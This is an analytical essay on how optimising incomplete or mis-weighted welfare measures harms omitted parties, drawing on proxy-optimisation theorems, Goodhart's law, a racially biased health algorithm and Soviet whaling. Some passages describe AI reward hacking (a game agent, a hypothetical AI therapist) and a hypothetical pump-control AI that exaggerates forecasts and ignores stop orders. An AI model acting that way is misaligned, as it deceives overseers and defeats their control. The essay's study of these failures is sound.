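| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Suppose both people start with a welfare of 3, for a total of 6. They are using only 16 of the 20 units of money, so an optimiser could begin by giving the other 4 to the resident, which would raise the total to 6.58, close to the best possible. After that, the resident can gain only if the foreigner loses. The resident gains 0.42 when the foreigner's welfare falls from 3 to 2, but only 0.08 when it falls from 1 to 0. Optimisation ends with the resident at 4.25 and the foreigner at 0, so the total has fallen from 6 to 4.25. A little extra money would then do 19 times as much good for the foreigner as for the resident.

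If both start at 2, the total rises from 4 to 4.25. It could have reached 6 on the way if the optimiser had spent all the spare resources on the resident and then stopped. Someone who compared only the start and the end would still call this a success.

Whether this outcome is better or worse than the start depends on how true value combines people's welfare. The resident and the foreigner each started with 2. The resident gained 2.25 and the foreigner lost everything he had, so the simple sum rose from 4 to 4.25. A prioritarian who takes the square root of each person's welfare before adding would find that the total fell from 2.83 to 2.06, and would judge the outcome worse. The optimiser would have acted the same way whichever method of adding was right.

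The floor matters even more than the start. If the foreigner could fall to −5, the resident would end at 4.32 and the total would be −0.68. The resident would gain 0.07 from the foreigner's last five units of loss.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends videos and articles. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers measure only revenue and engagement, because the other two are hard to record. In the simulation, true value rose at first, levelled off and then fell below its starting point. The same happened when the measure used any other pair of the four.

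Some invented starting values show how much it would help to include more in the measure. If revenue and engagement start at 2, diversity and well-being start at 6, and every floor is 0, the total starts at 16. Optimising a measure that weighs revenue and engagement equally could raise the total to 20, with all four at 5, before lowering it to 14.1. If the measure included three of the four, the total would end at 17.3, above where it started, but the fourth would still end at 0.

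### When the total falls

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for a condition under which optimising any incomplete measure must end badly, and proposed one called compactness. It concerns the set of states that the resource limit allows and that reach at least a given level of true value, such as 4, ignoring the floors. Compactness means, roughly, that whatever the level, nobody can keep moving in one direction forever without leaving this set. Neth's example meets the condition because pushing the foreigner further down frees less and less for the resident, so the total eventually drops below any given level.

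They proved that compactness is necessary and sufficient for a strong guarantee. If it holds, then for any incomplete measure and any level of true value, however low, there is a floor low enough that full optimisation ends at or below that level. Compactness is plausible where extra resources do less good the more people already have, as economists usually assume about money.

It can also fail, as in another of Neth's examples, where the limit is $x+y\le 5$, true value is $x+2y$, and the measure counts only $y$. Each unit taken from the omitted party gives the counted party a unit worth twice as much. With floors of 0, maximising the measure leads to $y=5$ and a true value of 10, the best available. If the omitted party's floor were −5, true value would be 15, an improvement by the assumed weights even though the omitted party does terribly.

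One of Neth's two objections to compactness is that it guarantees harm only if the floors are low enough, and they may not be. For example, when both people start at 2, compactness holds, but the total still ends higher than it began because the foreigner's welfare cannot fall below 0.

The other objection is that compactness rules out any limit on how bad things can get. Suppose we rescale the total in the first example to lie between 0 and 1, keeping the ranking of outcomes the same. Every state now has a value of at least 0, even those where the foreigner is a million units down, so the set of states at or above 0 is unbounded and compactness fails. But the optimiser still does the same damage. If both people start at 3, true value on the new scale falls from 0.998 to 0.986. Because rescaling can make the condition fail without changing the harm, the condition has not identified the harm's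 cause.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every state with the highest true value leaves at least one omitted party above its floor. Fully optimising the measure sends all the omitted parties to their floors, so it cannot reach any of those states when the condition holds. Neth defends the condition by imagining the parties bargaining over a fixed budget. A measure that omits some parties is like a deal made without them, and a deal that is good for everyone is unlikely to give those parties nothing.

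Missing the best state is a weak objection to optimisation if things still improve, so Actual Balance compares the result with the present. It holds if some omitted party is now above its floor and every possible state with that party at its floor is worse than the present one. Optimisation must then make things worse. In the example, the best total with the foreigner at 0 is 4.25. Actual Balance holds if both people start at 3, because their total of 6 is more than 4.25. It fails if they start at 2, for a total of 4, although Minimal Balance holds in both cases.

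Actual Balance comes close to assuming the theorem's conclusion. It holds when things would be worse with a certain party at its floor, and the theorem adds that the optimiser will send that party there. The condition is useful because an assessor can check it, at least roughly, without knowing the exact formula for true value, by asking whether the world would be worse than today's if this party had as little as possible and everybody counted had as much as possible.

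The same example shows how much a better measure would be worth. Neth uses "ideal proxy loss" for the gap in value between the best state and the one that optimisation reaches, which here is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. Finding out how the foreigner is doing and including him properly would be worthwhile if it used up less than 2.4 units of value. Compared with doing nothing, optimising the incomplete measure loses 1.75 if both start at 3 and gains 0.25 if both start at 2. Someone who looked only at the gain would conclude that the incomplete measure was fine.

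### When leaving someone out does no harm

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against concluding that every proxy becomes harmful or that stronger optimisation always makes things worse. The theorem assumes that everyone's welfare uses up something the counted parties could have had, and this is often false.

If harming a party left out of a measure would not improve the score, that party is safe only when the optimiser is careful. A tax office that leaves seals out of its targets cannot collect more tax by making seals miserable, so it has no reason to harm them, but it has no reason to avoid harming them either. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a worst case in which a robot destroys a huge amount of something outside the measure for a tiny gain inside it. Their more hopeful results depend on assuming an efficient robot that never wastes resources.

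Those a measure omits can also be useful to those it counts. World Animal Protection's *Economics and Animal Welfare* (2014), a set of lecture notes, lists ways in which treating animals well benefits a farmer financially. Healthy animals need fewer visits from the vet, and gentle handling goes with faster growth and better milk flow. Cattle that aren't hit during loading have fewer bruises, so the abattoir throws away less meat. *Animal welfare and efficient farming* argues that the industry is more likely to prioritise welfare once it recognises these financial benefits.

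A farmer who maximises profit protects cows' welfare only when doing so is profitable. Suppose that, per cow and year, gentle handling costs $20 and adds $60 of milk, dry bedding costs $30 and adds $40, and time outdoors costs $80 and adds $10. The farmer will provide the first two but not the third, however much the cows would enjoy it. NZIER, a New Zealand economics consultancy, notes that higher-welfare farming tends to mean giving up some productivity. Faunalytics' *Economic Benefits Of Higher Welfare In Broiler Chickens* describes research that makes a case for government involvement despite the productivity benefits of higher welfare, because markets are unlikely to provide enough of it. The farmer could also lose the financial reason to provide dry bedding, for example if a cheap drug kept cows healthy on wet bedding.

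The remaining protection for people a measure leaves out is the sympathy of those it counts. In Neth's example, suppose the resident gains a tenth of a unit of welfare whenever the foreigner gains one. Optimising a measure that counts only the resident then helps the foreigner too, and he ends at 0.86 instead of 0. This indirect inclusion works only if the sympathy is strong enough. If the resident gains less than one nineteenth of a unit for each unit the foreigner gains, the optimiser still reduces the foreigner's welfare to 0.

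### Counting everyone with the wrong weights

Even a measure that leaves nobody out can miss much of their welfare. *Animal Welfare Science, Performance Metrics, and Proxy Failure* (Browning and Veit, 2023) describes how animal scientists came to rely on heart rate and stress hormones, which were easy to measure and looked objective. But a calm hen can do very well on a stress test even if it is bored. Browning and Veit think relying on these measures is partly why the field overlooked good experiences for so long.

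A measure can fail even if it leaves nothing out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies "tradeoff proxies", which are measures that rise with every feature people care about but trade those features off at the wrong rates. A tradeoff proxy for welfare counts everyone but gives some people too much weight and others too little.

In Neth's example of a wrong weight, the true weights of the resident and the foreigner are equal, but the analyst multiplies the foreigner's welfare by a weight of her own before adding it.

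| Weight on the foreigner | Resident | Foreigner | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 0.5 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 0.1 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 0.05 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

A weight that is half what it should be does little damage. At 0.05, the foreigner is included in every calculation but ends up exactly where he would have been if the measure had left him out. The threshold is again one nineteenth. A 3 percent discount rate divides a loss a century away by 19.2, which puts its weight just below that threshold. The numbers in the example are arbitrary, but errors of this size are plausible. The lowest neuron-based weight for a chicken is about a hundred-thousandth of Fischer's median, so at least one of those figures is wrong by far more than a factor of 19.

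The shape of the resource limit also matters. If the limit were $x+y\le 5$, so that one person could always gain exactly what the other gave up, the foreigner would get nothing at a weight of 0.99 and everything at 1.01.

The Pareto frontier is the set of states in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Cross and colleagues proved that if each feature has an upper and a lower limit, the worst of these states scores highest on some measure that rises with everyone's welfare. In their example, an AI system runs a restaurant and has accurate figures for meals served and customer satisfaction. It values both, but if it puts too little weight on satisfaction, it can end up serving as many bad meals as possible.

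Inclusion still provides some protection. If a measure rises with each person's welfare, its maximum cannot be a state in which one person could gain at nobody's expense. In Neth's example, maximising a tradeoff proxy cannot leave both people at 0, where the total would be lowest. The lowest total it can produce is 4.25. Such a measure could lead to the worst possible state only if the range of possible states had a shape that Cross and colleagues themselves call "not terribly natural".

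### Possible and probable harm

Cross and colleagues also ask whether testing could catch a bad measure. They imagine an AI system that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People rate the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes the trains crash. The system's ratings match people's on the first three settings, but it rates the crash at 1. Testing a setting picked at random would show agreement three times out of four, but the system would choose the crash every time.

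More switches make the problem worse. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, so a system could agree with people on more than 99.9999 percent of them and still prefer the worst one. If the world varies continuously, a measure can reach any accuracy short of 100 percent and still be highest at the worst state. Cross and colleagues show this by adding a very thin spike to the true values at that state.

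These results show that disastrous measures exist, but not that anyone is likely to build one. The spike is included only to make the proof work, and a health ministry has no reason to put one in its budget formula. Cross and colleagues expect that most natural measures that pass a strict test would be well aligned with what people want. Their model doesn't assign probabilities to the possible measures, so it can't be used to estimate the chance of a disaster.

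Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, go further and argue that disaster is the normal result of giving a sufficiently capable optimiser a fixed objective that judges only outcomes. They calculate the minimum information about people's values that a designer would have to supply to make such an objective safe, which is roughly the information needed to identify a safe outcome divided by the chance that the optimiser could bring that outcome about. Most outcomes are out of reach in any given situation, so the designer has to supply a long list of alternatives. For an AI system that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries.

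The result depends heavily on those assumptions. Suppose that one outcome in 100 is safe, the optimiser has a one-in-a-million chance of being able to reach any given outcome, and the designer wants at least an even chance of safety. The minimum is then about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is smaller than most phone photos. The main theorem also assumes that the designer can infer nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another. Welfare does allow such inferences, since anyone who knows that a hen suffers in a small cage can guess that she would suffer in one a centimetre wider. Marklund and colleagues consider groups of similar outcomes with the same value, and argue that the minimum would often stay large, but they still treat different groups as unrelated.

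They also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Even a measure that contains very little information about what people value can do some good if the optimiser is weak enough. In Neth's example of two people, the total likewise rises while there are spare resources and falls once the optimiser starts taking from the foreigner. Limiting optimisation is therefore an obvious safeguard, although it also limits how much good an optimiser can do.

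### Means that become ends

A measure can also harm the people it counts. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy study measures that reward steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. Such measures are common, partly because designers often learn what people value by watching what they choose. If a woman picks vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may hate them and want to be healthy. A system that cannot distinguish these motives may cook her cabbage every night when she would have preferred a healthy ice cream.

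Their main example has three states. An agent spends most of its time waiting, which has a value of 0. To reach a goal with a large value, it must pass through a stepping stone with a value of −1, and after the goal it returns to waiting. Say the goal is worth 20 and the wait lasts 100 periods on average. The loop is then worth about 0.19 per period. Suppose the measure gives the stepping stone +1 because it leads to the goal. The loop now scores about 0.21 per period, but staying on the stepping stone scores 1. The agent therefore stays there forever, at a true value of −1 per period, the worst possible.

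Marklund and colleagues apply this to an imaginary AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist washing their hands for a minute, then for longer and longer, until the patient recovers. A measure learned from these sessions might reward each short success. Because a cured patient stops coming, a therapist would then score highest by never asking for more than a minute. The patient would never recover, despite having full standing in the measure.

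Such a mistake is dangerous when the goal is hard to reach often and the stepping stone is easy to repeat but bad in itself. The proof covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic settings to later work. They do cite a real case from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an AI agent had to climb a ladder to get a key. Its learned reward gave credit for being near the top, so the agent stayed there.

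### What to check

Someone who is judging a measure can ask four questions about each omitted party.

| Question | Less danger | More danger |
|---|---|---|
| What does the party's welfare cost? | It is free, or it pays for itself | It uses resources that could raise the score |
| How low is the party's floor? | The worst possible outcome is mild | The party could suffer terribly, or many more could suffer |
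| How far above the floor is the party now? | It has little left to lose | It has a lot left to lose |
| How strong is the optimisation? | An official chooses between a few options | A program keeps searching through millions |

The answers have to be read together, because the strength of optimisation does not determine the harm by itself. Strong optimisation does not threaten the tax office's seals as long as the office is careful and protecting them does not worsen its result on the measure. Even a choice between two options, which is weak optimisation, can be a disaster if one of them happens to be terrible for somebody outside the measure.

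A party with little left to lose may also be in less danger only because it has already been harmed. For example, caged hens' welfare costs money, but many hens may already be so close to the floor that further optimisation can hardly make their individual lives worse. However, the model has a fixed list of parties, and farmers can add hens. If a feature represents the total welfare of all hens instead of the welfare of one hen, its floor is much lower, because each extra hen with a bad life lowers the total.

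## Telling an incomplete measure from gaming or bad execution

When an institution pursues a welfare measure and somebody ends up worse off, the measure may have left that person out, or staff may have faked the figures or made mistakes. An investigator has to find out which, because auditors can catch fraud and training can prevent mistakes, but neither helps people the measure omits.

A hypothetical county judges its ambulance service by how quickly crews reach patients in the main town. Over two years, the average response time there falls from 9 minutes to 7, while people in the outlying villages wait longer and more of them die. An investigator can ask three questions, in this order.

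| Question | Cause if the answer is yes | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Would the harm vanish if every figure were honest? | Gaming | Crews press the "arrived" button early, so managers think they can spare an ambulance and take one from the villages |
| Would it vanish if staff pursued the measure without error? | Bad execution | An old map makes dispatchers send village ambulances to town calls that a nearer crew could take |
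| Would it vanish only if the measure counted somebody or something it omits? | An incomplete measure | Managers move ambulances into town because only the town's times count |

A figure is "honest" here if it records what the people who set the measure meant it to record. If the service stopped the clock by sending a cyclist with no medical training, the recorded time would be correct but not honest, because the county wanted to know when help arrived.

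Honesty comes first because nobody can judge how well a service performed from false figures. Incompleteness comes last because almost any harm would vanish if the measure penalised it, whatever its cause. The county could stop early button presses by deducting points for them, but the cause would still be fraud.

### Goodhart's law

People often explain failures like these with Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical patterns tend to break down when officials try to use them for control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways the link between a proxy and a goal can break, three of which can happen without anyone cheating.

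The regressional variant comes from noise. Suppose a charity's score for each programme is the good it really does plus a random error. The highest scores then tend to belong to programmes that are good and also lucky. If both parts follow a normal distribution, the expected true value $G$ of a programme with score $m$ is

$$E[G\mid M=m]=\mu+\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,(m-\mu)$$

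where $\mu$ is the average, $\sigma_G^2$ the variance of true values and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance of the errors. If the average is 4 and the two variances are equal, a programme that scores 10 probably does about 7 units of good. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which compares this to picking basketball players by height alone, calls it the easiest variant to beat, since the charity can correct its expectations with Bayes' rule. Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid it. Both are right, because the charity can learn to expect 7 but cannot make the programme do 10.

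This charity still chose better than average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the result can be worse when very large errors are common. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true values, a higher score goes with a lower true value among the top scorers. A donor who insisted on the highest score could do worse than one who accepted a slightly lower one.

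In the extremal variant, the link between proxy and goal holds in the range where people observed it but fails outside it. Faster ambulances save lives until crews drive so fast that they crash. In the causal variant, acting on the measure changes the link. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind.

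Only the adversarial variant requires somebody else with different goals. Its best-known example is a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the British paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. The count of dead cobras could be accurate, but it no longer showed how many wild cobras people had killed. An investigator should call this gaming. But somebody with different goals can also do damage without any trick, by working so hard for a reward that the measure stops tracking its purpose.

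An incomplete measure doesn't have to involve Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a proxy and a goal to collapse. The planning ministry's total for residents may never have tracked foreigners' welfare, in which case there was no relationship to collapse.

### When the number becomes the goal

An institution can also forget what its measure was for. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes people or groups with rich, subtle or still-forming values, whose surroundings offer them a simplified version of those values, usually a number. Value capture happens when the simplified version comes to dominate their decisions and they haven't adapted it to their own circumstances. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes Nguyen's shorter spoken definition, in which "the simplified version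 takes over". One of Nguyen's examples is a couple on holiday who refused to go to the opera because it would not add enough steps to their fitness trackers.

Using a proxy is not value capture if people stay in control of it. Someone uses a step count for their own purposes if they track it for three months, ask themselves whether they feel any healthier, and stop tracking if they don't.

Nguyen also separates value capture from bad incentives, using a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. After a magazine began ranking the schools, those that kept to a special mission, such as serving poor local communities, fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants. Many deans gave up their missions, perhaps unwillingly. But most applicants seemed to want the highest-ranked school for its own sake. If the rankings stopped affecting money and jobs,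 the deans might return to their missions, while the applicants would probably still want the top school.

Governments can be captured by a measure too. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen cites, the index's committee warned loudly that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the warning and competed to move up, although a higher rank brought no concrete reward.

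If the ambulance managers have come to believe that their job is to be quick in town, they will sincerely say that the measure leaves nothing out. The investigator then has to find out why the county set up the service, from the law that created it or from the people who pay for it and depend on it.

### Spending as a stand-in for illness

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to help choose who gets them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identifies it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum.

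The team obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used one year of a patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict the cost of their care the next year. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers compared the scores with the actual cost of patients' care and with their diagnoses and laboratory results.

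At the automatic cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those selected. The researchers then simulated a correction, replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of the selected group to 46.5 percent, which does not mean that 46.5 percent of Black patients would have received extra care.

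The claims recorded what insurers and patients had really spent, so more honest figures would not have helped. Better predictions would not have helped either. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059, so the algorithm did not underestimate White patients' costs relative to Black patients'. The problem was that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of doctors, and doctors' own perceptions of Black patients. Even a perfect forecast of spending would rank a patient who was going to receive less care below an equally ill patient who was going to receive more.

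Adding illness to the measure did help. The team trained three new algorithms in the same way on the same patients, changing only what each one had to predict. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3 percent.

| What the algorithm predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
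| Costs of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

When the algorithm predicted illness instead of spending, the share of Black patients nearly doubled, but the algorithm missed some expensive patients. The share is still well below the simulated 46.5 percent, probably because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, while a working algorithm has to predict them.

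The algorithm was therefore an incomplete measure because, although it left no patient out, it omitted illness that had not led to spending. Total spending was a poor target even for a hospital that wanted value for money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that saving money was part of the aim, but they report that these programmes do not reduce costs overall and mainly prevent medical crises.

Doctors could correct the scores but did so only slightly. The patients who enrolled were 19.2 percent Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and picking the sickest of them would have given 26.9 percent.

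The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When it and the researchers predicted a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, an 84 percent reduction. New York's regulators told UnitedHealth, Optum's parent company, to either show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it, according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. The 17.7 percent figure describes one hospital's patients in the mid-2010s, so it is weak evidence about the tools that hospitals use in 2026.

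### Whales by the ton

Soviet whaling is a harder case because it involved extensive lying. Ivashchenko and Clapham (2014), in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them, about a third, to the International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits. The fleets killed 48,721 humpbacks in the Antarctic but reported only 2,710.

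State planners gave each fleet annual and monthly targets. In *Soviet Illegal Whaling*, Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell (2011) reconstructed this system from interviews with former whalers and once-secret reports. Crews received a 25 percent bonus for meeting a target and 60 percent for beating it by a fifth. Planners often based the next target on the last result. The Sovetskaya Rossia fleet had to produce 128,500 tons in the 1961–62 season and produced about 141,900. Its next target was 138,150 tons, which it also exceeded.

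The main figure was gross output, the estimated weight of every whale caught. The ministry in charge also ran the fishing industry, where the weight of the catch is close to the weight of the food, but whalers threw much of each animal away. Suppose a crew can either catch three 40-ton whales in a day and save 5 tons of product from each, or catch two and save 15 tons from each. The plan rewarded catching three, which gives 120 tons of output and 15 tons of product, over catching two, which gives 80 tons of output and 30 tons of product. The plan also set separate targets for particular products, but missing one did not reduce the gross figure. In 1964 the Dalniy Vostok fleet delivered 116 percent of its planned output but only 81 percent of its planned food-grade blubber.

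Crews did most of the killing to meet the plan. Officials hid it from other countries by sending false catch data abroad, but kept the true records at home for research and administration. Inspectors on board were supposed to enforce the international rules, but they received the same bonuses as the crew. In 1966 they recorded that 73.1 percent of the Dalniy Vostok's catch broke the rules, and explained that legal whales alone would not have met the plan.

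If the fleets had reported their catches honestly, the same catches would have killed just as many whales, but other countries might have intervened. Large-scale unrestricted catches ended after international observers came aboard in 1972, though some falsification continued and many stocks had already collapsed. The false reports also led the Commission to loosen a limit that protected females. Soviet fleets killed many small female sperm whales and reported them as males. Because the Commission believed that whalers were taking too many males, it lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres, which exposed more of the already depleted females to hunting.

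The fleets made mistakes in execution, such as catching more whales than the factory ship could process and letting carcasses rot, but a fleet that pursued gross output perfectly would have killed even more.

The remaining explanation is what the plan omitted. Counting usable products would have reduced the waste. Counting future catches would have given planners a reason to leave enough whales to breed, even if they cared only about people. But neither change would have counted the whales' own welfare, and a well-managed industry would still have killed whales every year. The diagnosis therefore depends partly on which harm the investigator wants to explain.

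The ministry also knew about the problem. In 1968, inspectors on the Dalniy Vostok received two telegrams at once, one calling illegal catches unacceptable and the other suggesting another 12,000 tons on top of the plan. They warned the captains, and the catch fell to zero for three days. The killing later resumed because the fleet could not meet its target any other way. Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century* argues that the slaughter lacked the profit motive behind most environmental crimes. Ivashchenko and Clapham qualify this slightly, because internal reports suggest that the big new fleets were profitable until the end of the 1960s, at prices the state set for itself.

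### Where the test is unclear

Causes can combine so that no single repair removes all the harm. Suppose the ambulance service's failings cause ten extra deaths a year in the villages. Stopping the early button presses would prevent two, and counting the villages would prevent six. Doing both would prevent all ten, because once village times count, crews have a reason to fake those as well. Two of the deaths can be prevented only by making both repairs, so any exact division of blame between the causes would be arbitrary. An investigator can still report how many deaths each repair would prevent alone and how many they would prevent together.

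Gaming and incompleteness also overlap when a measure allows the behavior that exploits it. Neth describes a university department that judges its research by counting publications and floods journals with variations of the same paper. This is gaming if a dean set the target and the researchers are exploiting it. But if the department chose the target itself and no longer cares about originality, there is nobody to cheat, and the case looks more like an incomplete measure combined with value capture. A useful test is whether the people who set the measure would object if they learned what was happening. Soviet officials knew that whalers were wasting carcasses and kept counting gross output, so the waste was a fault of the plan.

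### Signs of an incomplete measure

An incomplete measure often looks like a success. The number improves, auditors find no problem, and any complaints come from outside the counted group. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used health algorithms, including the one Obermeyer's team studied, it judged them by how well they predicted costs. An auditor using that standard would have had no reason to notice that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. The patients were unlikely to complain either, since people who never hear about a programme don't know that a score kept them out of it.

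In the whaling case, the damage showed up abroad, where shore stations in Australia and New Zealand closed because too few humpbacks were left. But scientists on the Soviet fleets also reported that whalers had almost wiped out three humpback stocks, and their reports were kept secret. The scale of the damage became public only after the Soviet Union had ended, when a Russian presidential adviser disclosed it to a conference of 1,500 marine mammal scientists, according to the editors' account in Berzin's memoir *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*. An investigator should therefore look for warnings that an institution has filed away as well as for public protests.

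A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a measure leaves someone out, because a good measure also improves, passes its audits and draws few complaints. It is weakest when the omitted party cannot complain, as with the chickens that shoppers eat in place of beef to help the climate. Full optimisation can push every omitted party's welfare to its minimum, but that result doesn't show whether a particular institution has gone that far, so the investigator needs comparisons.

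| Compare | A gap suggests |
|---|---|
| The recorded figure with an independent count of the same thing | Gaming |
| The score achieved with the best score the institution could have achieved | Bad execution |
| The score with how an omitted party or need is doing | An incomplete measure |

Comparing reported with actual humpback catches immediately shows the false reporting. The health algorithm's predicted costs matched actual costs, and researchers found the problem only when they compared its scores with how sick patients were. They could do this because the hospital already had the diagnoses and laboratory results. If the ambulance service has never recorded how long villagers wait, its investigator will have to start timing those calls before making the last comparison.

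## Whether faithful execution of a flawed measure is a separate safety problem

The three questions about the ambulance service can show that the figures were honest and nobody made a mistake, yet villagers died because the measure left them out. An AI system can likewise be honest, obedient and competent and still do great harm, because its objective leaves out someone its actions affect. Some people regard this as a separate danger from deceptive or disobedient AI. Others say it is an old problem, or that it has nothing to do with safety.

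An honest system tells its overseers what it is doing and what it expects to happen. An obedient one pursues the objective as written and stops when its overseers tell it to. A competent one makes no avoidable mistakes. If a system is all three and still does predictable harm, the fault lies in the objective rather than in deception, disobedience or error.

Suppose a water authority lets an AI system run its pumps, with the objective of supplying the region's homes and farms as cheaply as possible for the next ten years. Groundwater is the cheapest source, so the system pumps it heavily. Bills in the region fall, but wells dry up in a town across the border, and the drained clay underground compacts, so the aquifer will never again hold as much water. The authority's engineers know how much water the system is pumping and could stop it at any time.

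Suppose a second system received the same objective but picked up another goal in training, to keep the pumps running. It exaggerates its forecasts of demand and ignores an order to stop. The town and the aquifer end up in the same state as they did under the first system.

| Test | Faithful system | System with its own goal |
|---|---|---|
| Are its reports true? | Yes | No |
| Does it stop when an engineer tells it to? | Yes | No |
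| Does it keep the region's water as cheap as possible? | Yes | No |
| Do the town's wells survive? | No | No |

An inspector who looks for lies and disobedience would catch a system that pursues its own goal but pass one that causes harm by faithfully following a flawed measure. Calling the second system's harm a separate problem could mean that it has a different cause, takes different tests to find, or needs a different remedy. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

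### The case for a separate problem

The simplest argument is that a more honest or more obedient system would have done the same damage. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, offers a theory to support this argument. It draws on economists' work on delegation, in which a principal, such as a shop owner, hands a task to an agent, such as a manager. Delegation can go wrong because the agent has different aims or the principal cannot see what the agent is doing. LaCroix applies this to AI and adds that an AI system usually has many principals, who want different things.

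Problems can therefore arise with objectives, information or principals, and LaCroix argues that fixing one need not fix the others. A system can have a perfectly specified objective but be impossible to check. It can also work almost perfectly and in full view, yet serve one group in ways that harm another, as the faithful water system does. On this account, alignment is always for somebody and a matter of degree, so LaCroix would ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what drawbacks.

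In practice the three are hard to separate. LaCroix's main example is software that predicts where crime will happen by learning from arrest records, which reflect where officers have been more than where crimes took place. Officers make more arrests in heavily policed areas, so the software predicts more crime there and police send more officers. Arrests are a bad proxy for crime, the fault doesn't show in the records, and the residents have the least access to anyone who could correct it.

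LaCroix's scheme also has a gap, because its principals are human actors. They include people whom a system affects as well as those who build or buy it, so residents of the town across the border count as principals. But a fish cannot delegate a task, and a person born in 2080 has no values yet that a system could serve. A representative could speak for them, but the system would then be aligned with the representative, who might be wrong about what they need.

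Another argument is that tests of honesty and obedience would not detect harm to the town. A test of honesty compares what a system reports with what it expects, and a test of obedience compares what it does with what its overseers told it to do. Neither comparison includes the state of the town's wells. If the authority also judges performance by its own objective, the system gets the same mark whether the wells are full or dry.

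People also argue that greater capability makes the problem worse. A more capable system would find groundwater that a clumsy one would leave in place by accident. The formal results on optimisation support this argument whenever an omitted party's welfare uses up something the counted parties could have. LaCroix adds, as a structural claim and not a theorem, that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people.

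This argument distinguishes faithful execution of a flawed measure from bad execution, which better systems should reduce, but not from deception, because a system with a hidden goal also becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Greater capability can even help, since a better system might work out that the pumping will ruin the town's wells and tell the engineers, if it treats this as worth mentioning.

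Finally, parties that a measure omits often cannot object to it. LaCroix notes that people affected by AI systems often cannot inspect them, challenge their decisions or influence their objectives. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. They largely agreed with its published principles, and the company made some changes where they disagreed. This is a useful check on whether the company's values are eccentric, but a survey reaches only people who can answer it. Many of the people who will drink from the aquifer in 2080 have not been born yet.

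### King Midas

The most common objection is that all of this is familiar. In the Greek myth, King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. He got exactly what he had asked for, and then found that he could not eat. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the name "King Midas problem" for giving a machine an objective that differs from what people really want. The worry is older than Russell. Kevin Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, traces it to a 1960 article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wanted people to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". (Kevin Baum is not the Baum who wrote about standing.)

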